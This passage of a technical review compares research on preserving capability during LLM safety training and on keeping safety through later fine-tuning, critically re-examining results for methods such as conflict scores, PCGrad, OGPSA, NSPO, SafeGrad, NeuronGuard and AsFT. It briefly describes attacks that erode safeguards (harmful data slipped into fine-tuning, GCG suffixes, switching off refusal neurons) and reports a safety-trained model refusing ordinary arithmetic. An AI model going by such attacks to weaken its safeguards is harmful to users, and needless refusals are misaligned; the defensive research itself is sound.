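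The difference could still show up in the gradients, but a cosine may miss it, because text that a model already finds likely tends to give a shorter gradient and a cosine ignores length. Xie and colleagues' measure of unfamiliarity can't serve as a forecast, because it compares the model's mathematics answers before and after safety training, and a model that has stopped reasoning will write different answers. The average loss on the safety answers is available before training and takes only one pass through the data, with no gradients. A conflict score ought to forecast the lost capability better than this loss does.

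### A conflict score for each attention head

The most direct attempt at a forecast is *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, by Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026). They scored attention heads, the components with which a language model decides which earlier tokens to draw on. For each head $h$ they computed a safety gradient on 500 harmful prompts and a capability gradient on 500 MMLU questions, using only the head's query weights. The first factor of the score is a rescaled cosine:

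$$O(h) = \frac{1 - \cos(g_s, g_t)}{2}.$$

It is 0 when the gradients agree, 0.5 when they are perpendicular and 1 when they are opposite. The second factor comes from switching the head off and measuring how much MMLU accuracy and the refusal rate change. Cai and colleagues rank the heads on each change, from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest, and combine the ranks:

$$S(h) = \exp\big(\text{rank}_{\text{MMLU}}(h) - \text{rank}_{\text{refusal}}(h)\big), \qquad C(h) = O(h)\,S(h).$$

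A head with a cosine of −0.14 has $O = 0.57$. If it ranks at 0.9 for MMLU and 0.2 for refusal, its sensitivity is $e^{0.7} \approx 2.0$ and its conflict score is about 1.15. Swapping the two ranks lowers the score to 0.28.

Cai and colleagues sorted the heads of three chat models into four equal groups by this score, then trained one group at a time with LoRA and froze the rest. They trained on 10,000 examples, half harmful requests and half harmless ones. The design is good because it varies which heads are trained while keeping their number and the data fixed. The first number in each table cell is general capability, an average of MMLU, a commonsense test and two mathematics tests. The second is safety, the average success at resisting three sets of harmful prompts.

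| Heads trained | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.10 / 67.22 | 76.89 / 57.33 | 35.47 / 50.11 |
| All | 36.78 / 90.61 | 49.91 / 88.67 | 26.07 / 73.03 |
| Random quarter | 57.81 / 94.43 | 70.47 / 78.56 | 30.86 / 66.07 |
| Highest-conflict quarter | 56.02 / 91.79 | 54.83 / 77.32 | 19.27 / 70.22 |
| Lowest-conflict quarter | 61.34 / 92.62 | 73.29 / 81.50 | 32.54 / 65.14 |

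Training the low-conflict heads preserved more capability than training the high-conflict heads in every model, by 18.5 points on Qwen. It also preserved more than training a random quarter of the heads, a more demanding comparison, by 3.5 points on Llama, 2.8 on Qwen and 1.7 on Mistral, but it left Llama and Mistral slightly less safe than training the random quarter did. Each number is an average of three training runs, but Cai and colleagues don't report how much the runs varied, so a gap of 1.7 points is hard to judge.

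Most of the improvement over training all the heads comes from training fewer of them. On Qwen, training a random quarter of the heads recovered 20.6 points, compared with 23.4 for the low-conflict quarter. The conflict score looks more useful for finding heads to avoid training. High-conflict heads did far worse than random ones on Qwen and Mistral, though only 1.8 points worse on Llama.

Not all of the lost points reflect lost knowledge. Training on all heads barely changed Qwen's MMLU score (68.6 to 67.8) but lowered its score on the GSM8K mathematics problems from 91.0 to 24.2. In the examples that Cai and colleagues print, the damaged model skips the working and gives only a number, or it refuses to calculate a babysitter's pay.

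### Whether the score predicts the loss

Cai and colleagues measure the capability lost to safety training per point of safety gained. They then correlate that ratio with the average conflict score of the four groups, and repeat the analysis with heads sorted by each factor alone.

| Heads sorted by | Overall cost (Llama, Qwen, Mistral) | MMLU cost (Llama, Qwen, Mistral) |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine alone | 0.96, 0.62, 0.77 | −0.13, 0.52, 0.67 |
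| Sensitivity alone | 0.99, 0.46, 0.73 | 0.96, −0.10, 0.85 |
| Combined score | 0.95, 0.73, 0.95 | 0.99, 1.00, 0.94 |

Each correlation is computed from four points. If the data are normally distributed, the two-sided p-value is then exactly $1 - |r|$, so $|r|$ has to exceed 0.95 to reach the usual 5% level. The combined score's correlation with overall capability loss is right at that threshold on Llama and Mistral and well below it on Qwen (p = 0.27).

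The results from the three models together are more convincing. In all three, the combined score correctly ranked the four groups by their drop in MMLU accuracy, which would happen by chance once in 24 × 24 × 24 = 13,824 attempts. But the gradients and the test of switching heads off also used MMLU questions. The result is therefore good evidence that the score can predict damage to the benchmark it was calibrated on, but much weaker evidence that it can predict damage to other capabilities.

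The cosine alone did not predict how much MMLU would fall on Llama, and the combined score was more consistent across all four groups, so the forecast depends mostly on the combination. However, the appendix reports that training the quarter of heads with the least conflict by cosine alone left general capability at 60.5 on Llama, 73.8 on Qwen and 33.1 on Mistral, about the same as with the combined score. The average cosine in those heads was clearly positive, between +0.18 and +0.34. Heads on which the two gradients agree may be a safe choice even if the cosine can't rank the others.

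The forecast becomes less reliable when the calibration data change. The appendix repeats the experiment on Llama and Qwen with only 100 calibration questions, first from MMLU and then from GSM8K. If the score predicts capability loss, general capability should rise from left to right in this table.

| Calibration data | Model | Highest conflict | Second | Third | Lowest conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
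| 500 from MMLU | Llama | 56.0 | 57.3 | 58.7 | 61.3 |
| 500 from MMLU | Qwen | 54.8 | 53.0 | 53.9 | 73.3 |
| 100 from MMLU | Llama | 55.6 | 57.9 | 59.1 | 63.2 |
| 100 from MMLU | Qwen | 73.9 | 64.9 | 72.7 | 74.7 |
| 100 from GSM8K | Llama | 59.4 | 58.4 | 62.1 | 54.7 |
| 100 from GSM8K | Qwen | 73.1 | 76.0 | 61.2 | 72.6 |

Llama follows the pattern with either 100 or 500 MMLU questions, but Qwen follows it with neither. With 500 questions, three of Qwen's four groups are equally bad and one is fine, so the correlation of 0.73 depends almost entirely on one point. With 100 questions, the highest-conflict heads kept nearly as much capability as the lowest-conflict heads and gained much more safety (84.6 against 75.8). By the paper's own measure of the tradeoff between capability and safety, they are the best of the four groups, yet Cai and colleagues describe the diagnosis as robust with 100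 samples.

With GSM8K as the calibration set, the rank correlation between conflict and overall capability loss is negative for both Llama (−0.4) and Qwen (−0.6). The low-conflict heads even did the most damage to Llama's GSM8K score. Cai and colleagues suggest that switching off a single head underestimates its importance for multi-step reasoning, because other heads can compensate. They may be right, but they don't test this, and a forecaster wouldn't know in advance which calibration set to trust.

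Another appendix result is hard to reconcile with any score that treats heads separately. Training the three higher-conflict quarters together left Llama's general capability at 57.8. Adding the low-conflict quarter lowered it a further 21 points, to 36.8, although training that quarter alone lowered it by only 4.8. The first-order formula sums a step's effect over parameters, so the effects of separate heads should add up. Some departure from additivity is normal, since accuracy isn't a loss function, but a fourfold difference suggests that the heads interact strongly.

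Developers also can't use the score to predict which model will lose the most capability. It ranks each head against the others in the same model, so the highest-conflict quarter has almost the same average score in Llama, Qwen and Mistral (1.27, 1.22 and 1.21). Yet training those heads lowered capability by 10, 22 and 16 points. Scoring is slow too, taking about a minute per head on one H800 GPU, or roughly 17 hours for Llama's 1,024 heads. A short trial run of the safety training might forecast the loss with less GPU time.

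### What PCGrad preserved and what it gave up

Cai and colleagues also repeated the experiment with PCGrad, which removes the part of each gradient that conflicts with the other. They used the MMLU questions to compute the capability gradient. Each cell again lists general capability first, then safety.

| Heads trained with PCGrad | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 59.71 / 89.76 | 74.14 / 77.04 | 38.59 / 58.94 |
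| Random quarter | 60.21 / 89.82 | 57.72 / 74.63 | 35.76 / 65.86 |
| Highest-conflict quarter | 61.99 / 91.40 | 55.66 / 77.29 | 34.91 / 68.55 |
| Lowest-conflict quarter | 64.80 / 89.65 | 74.17 / 80.38 | 36.52 / 65.37 |

When all heads were trainable, PCGrad saved 23 points of capability on Llama, and the safety score was less than one point lower than after ordinary training. The safety score was 11.6 points lower on Qwen and 14.1 points lower on Mistral. These differences are 37% of the safety gain from ordinary training over the untrained model on Qwen and 61% on Mistral. Some of the capability PCGrad saved may just reflect weaker safety training.

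Mistral's MMLU score rose from 47.0 before any training to 53.1 after PCGrad. PCGrad adds the capability gradient to the update, so the model was in effect also being trained on MMLU questions. Cai and colleagues include no baseline trained on the same mixture without projection.

Projection should help most where conflict is greatest. It improved the high-conflict heads by 15.6 points on Mistral but only 0.8 on Qwen. Qwen's random heads scored 36.2 on GSM8K with PCGrad and 71.4 without it. PCGrad may have protected what the MMLU gradient represents but not mathematical working. Alternatively, Qwen's GSM8K score may be unstable under this kind of training, since it jumps between about 30 and 80 throughout the appendix.

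### OGPSA: keeping safety updates out of a capability subspace

Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Safety Alignment (OGPSA) is the method in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, where Sun and colleagues alter the safety gradient to protect capability. It works as follows:

1. Compute one gradient on helpful answers from the UltraFeedback dataset and another on factual answers from HaluEval, with 200 examples set aside for each.
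2. Turn the two gradients into perpendicular vectors of length 1, the columns of a matrix $U$, and drop the second if it nearly repeats the first.
3. At every training step, replace the safety gradient $g_s$ with $g_s - UU^\top g_s$.
4. Recompute $U$ from fresh batches every 5 steps of DPO, or every 30 steps of supervised fine-tuning.

With 10,000 safety examples and batches of 128, an epoch takes about 78 steps. The method therefore computes the subspace about 16 times in one epoch of DPO and about 8 times in three epochs of supervised fine-tuning.

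OGPSA removes overlap between the safety and capability gradients whether their inner product is positive or negative, whereas PCGrad acts only when it is negative. For example, if the capability gradient is (3, 1) and the safety gradient is (1, 2), their inner product is +5, so a safety step also improves capability and PCGrad leaves it unchanged. OGPSA subtracts half of (3, 1) from the safety gradient, which leaves (−0.5, 1.5). The step no longer improves capability, and its progress on safety falls from 5 to 2.5 per unit of step size. If OGPSA preserves capability, keeping safety updates out of the capability subspace was useful, but that doesn't establish that negative cosines caused the capability loss.

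The headline result is an "average gain" over ten benchmarks. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went through supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, OGPSA raised this figure from 33.98% to 42.74%. The average uses relative changes from the original model, so a benchmark with a tiny starting score can dominate it. SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, started at 3.33%. Plain training cut it to 0.53%, and with OGPSA it ended at 3.03%. Its contribution to the headline is

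$$\frac{3.03 - 0.53}{3.33} \times \frac{1}{10} \approx 7.5 \text{ percentage points},$$

out of a total improvement of 8.76.

| Benchmark | Before | Plain training | With OGPSA | Contribution to the 8.76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest (safety) | 65.50 | 92.50 | 90.50 | −0.31 |
| WildChat (safety) | 16.00 | 65.80 | 63.60 | −1.38 |
| Stereotype (safety) | 96.74 | 99.62 | 100.00 | +0.04 |
| StrongReject (safety) | 44.83 | 95.53 | 97.14 | +0.36 |
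| SimpleQA | 3.33 | 0.53 | 3.03 | +7.51 |
| GPQA | 34.18 | 30.98 | 31.31 | +0.10 |
| MMLU | 73.50 | 72.14 | 70.64 | −0.20 |
| IFEval | 64.33 | 51.94 | 63.96 | +1.87 |
| HHH | 88.77 | 88.36 | 88.98 | +0.07 |
| AdvGLUE | 77.55 | 66.92 | 72.35 | +0.70 |

The distortion is worse on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where SimpleQA contributes 15.8 points to an overall improvement of 13.2. Results on the other nine benchmarks combined therefore got slightly worse by this measure.

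A plain average is a fairer measure of OGPSA, and the method still does well. Across the six capability benchmarks, Qwen lost an average of 5.1 points with ordinary training and 1.9 with OGPSA, with almost the same average safety (88.4 and 87.8). On Llama, OGPSA reduced the loss from 6.3 points to 1.4, again at equal safety. Most of that reduction comes from IFEval, which tests instruction following, and AdvGLUE, which tests robustness to adversarially altered text. Qwen's MMLU score was lower with OGPSA than without it.

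Sun and colleagues also compare OGPSA with mixing 10,000 general examples into the safety data. The mixture preserved SimpleQA performance but weakened safety on both models. However, they tried only one mixing ratio, and the multi-task experiments showed how much tuning the ratio can matter. OGPSA was still faster than the mixture. Supervised fine-tuning took 1 hour 49 minutes by itself, 2 hours 56 minutes with OGPSA and 4 hours 5 minutes with the extra data.

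### What the OGPSA ablations say about forecasting

In one ablation, Sun and colleagues computed the subspace only once, at the start of training. This ablation comes closest to a forecast because the subspace depends only on gradients available before training.

| Subspace (Qwen2.5-7B) | DPO: SimpleQA | DPO: IFEval | Fine-tuning: SimpleQA | Fine-tuning: IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | 1.57 | 63.22 | 0.79 | 57.30 |
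| Computed once | 1.50 | 60.81 | 1.02 | 58.04 |
| Refreshed | 3.35 | 63.40 | 3.61 | 63.03 |

The fixed subspace gave these two abilities almost no protection. MMLU was the exception, and was slightly higher with the fixed subspace. Either the capability gradients turn substantially within a few dozen steps, or a single batch gives too noisy an estimate of them. Refreshing the subspace recomputes the gradients on new examples, which addresses both problems, so the ablation doesn't show which explanation is right. Either one would make a cosine measured once before training a less reliable forecast of capability loss.

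The choice of reference data affects how much factual recall survives safety training. After supervised fine-tuning, the SimpleQA score was 1.16% with the helpfulness direction alone and 3.70% with the truthfulness direction alone, as one might expect. But using 200 grade-school mathematics problems protected it nearly as well, at 3.44%, even though a researcher trying to forecast the loss of factual recall would be unlikely to measure conflict with arithmetic.

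Adding OGPSA to DPO also produced a safer model, raising the StrongReject score from 63.6 to 72.6. This is unexpected because, to first order, removing part of the safety gradient can only slow the fall in the safety loss. Adam's rescaling could be responsible, or the projection could act as a regularizer, but in either case OGPSA does more than remove interference.

Small differences between these runs deserve little weight. With 50, 100, 150 and 200 reference examples, IFEval after DPO was 61.2, 64.3, 61.9 and 63.4, with no trend. For supervised fine-tuning with 200 examples, the paper reports an HHH score of 89.97 in its main results and 87.07 in its ablations.

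### Projection in reinforcement learning

Null-space constrained policy optimization (NSPO), from Niu and colleagues, offers a stronger guarantee. They run 1,000 general examples on common sense, mathematics and code through the original model, and record the inputs to each weight matrix $W$ as the columns of a matrix $K$. Any update $\Delta$ with $\Delta K = 0$ leaves the matrix's outputs on those examples unchanged, because

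$$(W + \Delta)K = WK.$$

Niu and colleagues find the input directions that the general examples barely use and project every safety gradient onto them. If this constraint held exactly in every layer, no step, however large, could change the model's outputs on the recorded examples, because each layer would pass unchanged inputs to the next. The constraint is only approximate, because a direction counts as barely used when its eigenvalue of $KK^\top$ is below a chosen threshold. The proof also assumes plain gradient descent, and Adam's entry-by-entry rescaling can move an update outside the barely used directions.

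NSPO preserved capability well. Across seven general benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average went from 58.9 to 59.1 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's from 43.6 to 43.0. On the HarmBench prompts, attack success fell from 13.8% to 0.5% on Qwen and from 7.5% to 0.2% on Llama. The projection increased the time per step on Llama by about 5%. Another method, BFPO, trains on helpfulness and safety preferences together, without projection. It preserved capability equally well (59.1 on Qwen and 44.2 on Llama), but attack success on Qwen was 11.3% after BFPO training.

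The most informative comparison is between NSPO and GRPO. Unconstrained GRPO made the models safe but damaged their general ability. Adding a KL penalty for departing from the original model preserved that ability but lost much of the safety. NSPO largely avoided both losses. This comparison isolates the effect of the projection better than anything in the OGPSA experiments, although Niu and colleagues show the result only as a chart. They also appear to have used a single penalty strength, which the paper gives as 0.1 in one place and 0.001 in another. A tuned penalty might have narrowed the gap between GRPO and NSPO.

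Niu and colleagues report standard deviations over three runs, which most papers in this literature do not. On GSM8K, however, most of those deviations match the sampling error of a single run on 1,319 questions (about 1.07 points at 81.65% accuracy), so they may not reflect differences between training runs.

NSPO doesn't compute a capability gradient, so it can't measure gradient conflict. Its projection works even though it is fixed before training, whereas a fixed subspace doesn't work for OGPSA. For general examples, the inputs to each layer may change less during training than the gradients do. If so, the share of the safety gradient outside NSPO's protected directions might forecast capability loss better than the cosine between the safety and capability gradients. Niu and colleagues don't report that share.

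*SAVeR²* applies a one-sided projection to reasoning models. It trains on safety and reasoning data together with GRPO, and corrects the safety gradient only when its inner product with the reasoning gradient is negative. The paper derives each step's tax from the same first-order formula as before. A forecaster could add up these values over training, but the main results don't compare them with the measured loss.

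Removing the protection from SAVeR² on the 7-billion-parameter model lowered its score on MATH-500 from 93.1 to 90.6 and on the coding test LiveCodeBench from 33.7 to 32.5. Even with protection, the LiveCodeBench score was about 6 points below the original model's 39.8, so the claim in SAVeR²'s abstract to have effectively eliminated the tax is too strong.

To keep more of the safety gradient, the protection also retains only the reasoning examples that conflict least with that gradient. This is questionable because a safety update would raise the loss most on the examples left out, and those presumably represent the abilities most in need of protection.

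### Why a helpful projection is not a forecast

OGPSA recomputes its reference gradients throughout training and responds to the current overlap, whereas a forecast has to rely on a measurement taken before training changes the parameters. The fixed-subspace ablation shows how much can be lost by measuring only at the start instead of recomputing.

Projection can also work when we don't know which safety datasets are worst. Two datasets with the same cosine can do very different amounts of first-order damage if their gradients differ in length. Projection removes that damage in both cases, so an experiment would find that it helps, even though the cosine would rank the two datasets as equally risky. Curvature can add further damage that neither the cosine nor the inner product measures at the start.

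Conversely, a conflict score could predict the capability loss perfectly and projection could still fail, for example if the model can only learn the safe behaviour by changing the same parameters that its mathematical ability depends on.

A proper test would compare many safety-training runs. Xie and colleagues produced a useful set of six by training s1.1-7B on three safety datasets, each in its original and rewritten forms. The training lowered reasoning accuracy by between 9.1 and 39.3 points. For each dataset, one could measure the cosine between the safety and reasoning gradients, their full inner product, and the average loss on the safety answers, all before safety training. With only six runs, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test would need more models to distinguish a good predictor from a mediocre one.

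## Does gradient projection keep safety through later fine-tuning?

Before later fine-tuning begins, the model already refuses harmful requests. Training on the user's data could undo this, so most projection methods alter the task gradient. Some of these methods keep unsafe answers below 5% even when a quarter of the user's examples are harmful. Whether projection is the reason is much less certain, because the experiments usually change several things at once.

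### SafeGrad step by step

Yi and colleagues designed SafeGrad for a company that fine-tunes models on data its customers upload. The company can't rely on the data being harmless, but it has a frozen copy of the original model and a small set of harmful prompts of its own, 100 by default. Each training step has four parts:

1. Compute the task gradient $g_t$ on a batch of the customer's data.
2. Compute the safety gradient $g_s$ on a batch of the company's harmful prompts. The safety loss is the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\theta_0} \,\|\, P_\theta)$ between the frozen model's output distribution and the current model's.
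3. If $g_t \cdot g_s < 0$, subtract from $g_t$ its component along $g_s$. Otherwise leave $g_t$ alone.
4. Update the parameters with the sum $g_t' + \rho\, g_s$, where $g_t'$ is the result of the third part and the weight $\rho$ is 1 by default.

A refusal loss trains the model only on the exact words of a stored refusal. The KL loss compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token, so each example constrains more of the model's behaviour to match the original.

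To test the method, Yi and colleagues mixed harmful requests and compliant answers into 1,000 training examples for SST2. They fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B-IT for 10 epochs, then gave it 1,000 new harmful prompts. The table shows the percentage of answers that Llama-Guard-3-8B, a safety classifier, flagged as unsafe.

| Method | 5% harmful data | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | SST2 accuracy at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
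| Plain fine-tuning | 34.9 | 51.0 | 53.0 | 54.1 | 53.8 | 94.0 |
| Safety examples mixed in | 3.1 | 16.7 | 24.2 | 32.7 | 37.5 | 94.3 |
| Safety prompt added after training | 3.7 | 7.3 | 13.6 | 14.2 | 19.7 | 93.5 |
| SafeGrad | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 93.9 |

With 5% harmful data, mixing 100 safety examples into the customer's data worked as well as SafeGrad. With higher shares of harmful data, SafeGrad's results barely change, while the other methods' results get much worse. The third row shows how much a simple method can do without changing any gradient. This method leaves out the safety instruction during training and adds one when people use the model.

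SafeGrad also worked on two other models. Averaged over the five harmful shares, 2.9% of answers were unsafe on Llama-3-8B and 5.8% on Qwen2.5-7B. SafeGrad used nearly four times as much GPU memory-time as plain fine-tuning, mostly because the frozen model has to process the safety prompts too.

### Projection or the KL loss?

The projection changes the task gradient very little. The strongest average conflict that Yi and colleagues measured was a cosine of −0.16, on purely harmful data. At that value, projection removes 2.6% of the gradient's squared length. At 25% harmful data, the cosine was −0.05, and projection removes 0.25%.

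A small share can still matter if it points the same way at every step. Suppose 5% of each step's length points consistently against safety and the rest changes direction at random. After 1,000 equal steps, the number in Yi and colleagues' training runs, the consistent part has moved the parameters 50 step lengths and the random part about 32. Real task gradients also have consistent parts, so this example exaggerates the effect, but it shows that the squared length removed per step isn't enough to judge whether the removed part matters.

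It helps to rewrite the update. When the gradients conflict, SafeGrad's step equals

$$g_t' + \rho\, g_s = g_t + \left(\rho + |\cos(g_t, g_s)|\,\frac{\|g_t\|}{\|g_s\|}\right) g_s.$$

SafeGrad's update is a weighted sum of the original task and safety gradients, and the weight on the safety gradient rises when the two conflict. At a cosine of −0.05, the weight rises from 1 to 1.05 if the gradients are equally long, and to 6 if the task gradient is 100 times as long as the safety gradient. Yi and colleagues don't report the lengths, so the projection's effect could be anywhere from negligible to dominant.

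Their results at 20% harmful data allow a partial comparison:

| Training method | Projection | Weight on safety | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | No | 0 | 54.1% |
| Safety examples mixed in | No | About 0.1 | 32.7% |
| SafeGrad with a refusal loss | Yes | At least 1 | 11.7% |
| SafeGrad with the KL loss | Yes | At least 1 | 4.4% |

The third row adds projection, but it also raises the weight on safety about tenfold. Mixing 100 safety examples with 1,000 others gives safety a weight of roughly 0.1, whereas SafeGrad adds a full safety gradient at every step. The 21-point improvement could come from either change. The fourth row changes only the safety loss, which removes most of the remaining unsafe answers.

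The choice of safety loss matters even more when safety data are scarce. With 10 safety examples and 10% harmful data, SafeGrad left 31.5% of answers unsafe with the refusal loss and 4.6% with the KL loss. Mixing in 100 safety examples without projection left 16.7% unsafe. Projecting against the gradient of ten refusals was a poor defence, perhaps because the model memorizes them quickly, after which projecting against their gradient protects little.

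Yi and colleagues never tested the KL loss without projection, so the ablation doesn't show which of the two kept the model safe. Another of their experiments comes close to that test. When they raised the KL weight $\rho$ from 0.5 to 100, the share of unsafe answers stayed between 3.4% and 4.4%, while accuracy fell from 93.9% to 92.8%. At a weight of 100 and a cosine this small, projection barely changes the update unless the task gradient is around a thousand times longer than the safety gradient. The KL loss alone, with a large weight, may therefore be enough to keep the model safe, while lowering accuracy by about one point.

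They also plot the cosine after projection, which is exactly zero, and call it clear visual proof that the method removes the conflict. But the projection formula guarantees a cosine of zero for any gradients. The projected gradient then passes through AdamW, a variant of Adam, which can reintroduce the conflict before the parameters change.

*ASCENT* (2026) has better controls, but it tests a related method, which alternates safety updates with task training and suppresses the parts of the task update that degrade safety. One control applies the whole safety gradient repeatedly. The other keeps the same schedule of safety updates but uses ordinary task training. All versions share the task data, LoRA settings, optimizer and number of task steps. Both controls were much safer than ordinary fine-tuning, and suppressing the harmful parts of the task update made the model safer still. Repeated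 safety training therefore explains much of that method's benefit, but not all of it.

### NeuronGuard

NeuronGuard, from Gao and colleagues, protects a model fine-tuned on harmless data against later attacks that use cleverly worded prompts or switch off the neurons that drive refusals. Its safety loss trains the model to refuse while its main safety neurons are switched off. These are 5% of the neurons in each layer, and NeuronGuard reselects them every 200 steps.

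When the safety and task gradients conflict, NeuronGuard picks one of them at random, removes its component along the other, and adds the result to the other. The table applies this to the two-parameter example, with a task gradient of (3, 1) and a safety gradient of (−1, 2). The last two columns show how much each loss falls per unit of step size, to first order.

| Update | Direction | Fall in task loss | Fall in safety loss |
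|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (2, 3) | 9 | 4 |
| Task gradient projected (SafeGrad, and NeuronGuard half the time) | (1.8, 3.4) | 8.8 | 5 |
| Safety gradient projected (NeuronGuard the other half) | (2.3, 3.1) | 10 | 3.9 |

In half of the conflicting steps, NeuronGuard makes slightly less progress on safety than it would by simply summing the gradients. Gao and colleagues want to avoid systematically favoring either objective, and they justify the projection mainly as preserving task accuracy. SafeGrad, by contrast, prioritizes safety in every conflict.

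NeuronGuard defended well against attacks after fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on SST2 gave unsafe answers to 35% of harmful prompts under GCG, an attack that searches for a disruptive string to append to the prompt. NeuronGuard reduced this to 1%. Under an attack that switches off safety neurons, it reduced the rate from 89% to 4%. SST2 accuracy fell only from 93% to 92%, but on Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on GSM8K's mathematics problems fell from 65% to 58%.

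Unlike Yi and colleagues, Gao and colleagues trained a version with the same losses but no projection. They summarize it together with three other reduced versions, saying only that each had either higher attack success or lower accuracy. It is therefore unclear which happened without projection, and this matters a great deal because the method is meant to protect accuracy. Replacing the refreshed set of neurons with one chosen in advance had a clearer effect, raising the neuron attack's success rate from 4% to 29%.

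### Safety-preserving fine-tuning

In January 2026 Zhang and colleagues proposed safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF), which removes the components of the task gradient that conflict with a low-rank subspace of safety gradients, rather than with a single gradient. SPF estimates this subspace from one example. They report that it maintains task performance and recovers nearly all of the original model's safety, even when the fine-tuning data are adversarial. They also prove that the task loss converges and that safety drift is bounded.

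Projecting against a small subspace can leave most of the task gradient intact. If a task gradient is unrelated to safety and a weight matrix has 4,096 output directions, projecting out 20 of them removes about 0.5% of the gradient's squared length. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang and colleagues support the premise that one example is enough with their finding that the gradients of different refusals mostly share their main directions. SafeGrad failed with ten refusals, which is a reason for caution, but it projects against only one direction at each step, so the two results don't contradict each other.

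### AsFT

The method in *AsFT* needs no safety examples. It takes the alignment direction, the difference between the weights of an aligned model and its unaligned base version, and penalizes every movement away from that line:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\|(I - C)\,\Delta W\|^2.$$

Here $\Delta W$ is the change in the weights since fine-tuning began, $C$ projects it onto the alignment direction, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. SafeGrad and SPF restrict movement only in the directions that matter for safety. AsFT does nearly the reverse, restricting movement in every direction except the alignment direction.

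The main experiments fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to sort news articles by topic (the AG News dataset), with 0% to 20% harmful data in the training set. On average, 4.1% of answers were unsafe with AsFT and 21.5% with plain fine-tuning, and AsFT was slightly more accurate (83.8% against 83.3%). On mathematics, AsFT reduced the share of unsafe answers from 56.0% to 14.4%.

AsFT may work mainly by keeping the model close to its starting weights. Harmful fine-tuning moves the weights almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, with less than a millionth of the movement's squared length along it. If that direction is a single vector, as the paper describes it, AsFT's penalty on perpendicular movement applies to nearly all of a harmful update.

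One ablation penalized movement along the alignment direction instead, and the model stayed as harmful as before. Both explanations predict this, because that penalty leaves almost every direction free. A more informative variant of AsFT is meant for developers who have no access to the base model. It estimates a harmful direction by training on harmful data and restricts movement along that direction only. This lowered unsafe answers from 14.8% to 9.0% on average, while the standard version, which restricts movement in nearly every direction, lowered them to 3.2%.

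Comparing against a plain penalty on distance from the starting weights would separate the two explanations, but *AsFT* doesn't test one. Its closest baseline is Lisa, which alternates between user data and safety data and limits how far the weights move between the two phases. With Lisa, 14.5% of answers were unsafe, but Lisa doesn't tie the model to its starting weights.

### The objection that safety has no directions of its own

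Projection is useful only if it can remove the harmful part of an update and keep the useful part. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) reports a case in which Safe LoRA, a 2024 method, failed badly at this. After fine-tuning ends, Safe LoRA projects the resulting weight change into a subspace based on the alignment direction. The table below shows its results on Qwen-3.5-4B, with the harmfulness score first in each cell and task accuracy second.

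| Model | SST2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.350 / 0.940 | 0.350 / 0.890 | 0.350 / 0.170 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.546 / 0.973 | 0.545 / 0.890 | 0.637 / 0.633 |
| Safe LoRA | 0.363 / 0.952 | 0.358 / 0.898 | 0.358 / 0.135 |

In every column, Safe LoRA returned the model almost to its state before fine-tuning. This looks like a success on the two classification tasks, because the model could already do them, but on GSM8K it erased almost everything the model had learned from fine-tuning.

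This is a problem for the whole literature, which relies heavily on SST2 and AG News. Yi and colleagues don't report how accurate Gemma was before fine-tuning, so we can't tell from their results how much of the task the model learned with SafeGrad. On GSM8K, SafeGrad's average accuracy was 6.2 points higher than plain fine-tuning's. The KL loss could explain this if the original model was better at mathematics than the plainly fine-tuned one.

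Ponkshe and colleagues argue against fixed safety subspaces in general. For each of five Llama and Qwen models, they subtracted the base model's weights from the aligned model's and used singular value decomposition to find the strongest directions of change. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful data. After training, they removed the part of the fine-tuning weight change that lay in those directions.

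Harmfulness and usefulness fell together as Ponkshe and colleagues removed more directions. For Qwen2.5-7B, the mixture had raised GSM8K accuracy from 74% to 81% and harmfulness from 1.30 to 1.96 on a five-point scale, and each number moved back toward its starting value as more directions were removed. Random directions were, if anything, better to remove than alignment directions. Removing the same number of either reduced harmfulness about as much, but removing alignment directions lowered accuracy more.

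They also measured what share of each weight change lay in the alignment directions. It was about the same for harmful training as for mathematics training, and about the same as for random directions. If harmful and harmless updates overlap equally with such a subspace, we can't use the amount of overlap to tell them apart even after training, let alone to forecast which will be harmful.

A third experiment compared the main subspaces of harmful, useful and safety-related weight updates in pairs. If safety had its own subspace, harmful and safety training should both alter it, in opposite ways, so their updates should overlap more than the other pairs. But harmful and safety updates were never the most similar pair. With ordinary aligned models, the harmful and useful updates overlapped most, and with models trained only on safety data, the useful and safety updates overlapped most.

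This third result is weaker evidence than the first two. The harmful and useful updates start from the same aligned model, which could by itself make them similar. The alignment update starts from the base model and comes from much longer and more varied training. The measure also ignores sign, so a pair of updates that reinforce each other gets the same score as a pair that cancel.

Another experiment by Ponkshe and colleagues is relevant to AsFT. They kept only the part of a harmful update that lies in the alignment directions, and the models still became more harmful. With three quarters of the directions kept, Llama-3.2-1B's harmfulness was 3.66, against about 3.55 for random directions and 2.80 before fine-tuning. So confining an update to an alignment subspace doesn't make it safe. AsFT's claim can still be true, because it concerns movement along a single line, and a subspace built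 from that line's components contains many other directions.

### How far recomputed gradients answer the objection

Defenders of projection can reply that Ponkshe and colleagues tested a different approach from SafeGrad's, using fixed subspaces computed from weight changes after training had finished. SafeGrad and NeuronGuard recompute the safety gradient at the current parameters and act only when it opposes the task gradient. They can therefore distinguish updates that work against safety from updates that support it, which a subspace alone cannot do because it includes both a direction and its opposite.

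The timing of the removal also matters. Deleting part of a finished update removes whatever the model learned through that part. If a method instead blocks a direction at every step, later gradients are computed on a model that hasn't moved in that direction, so training can find another way to learn the same skill.

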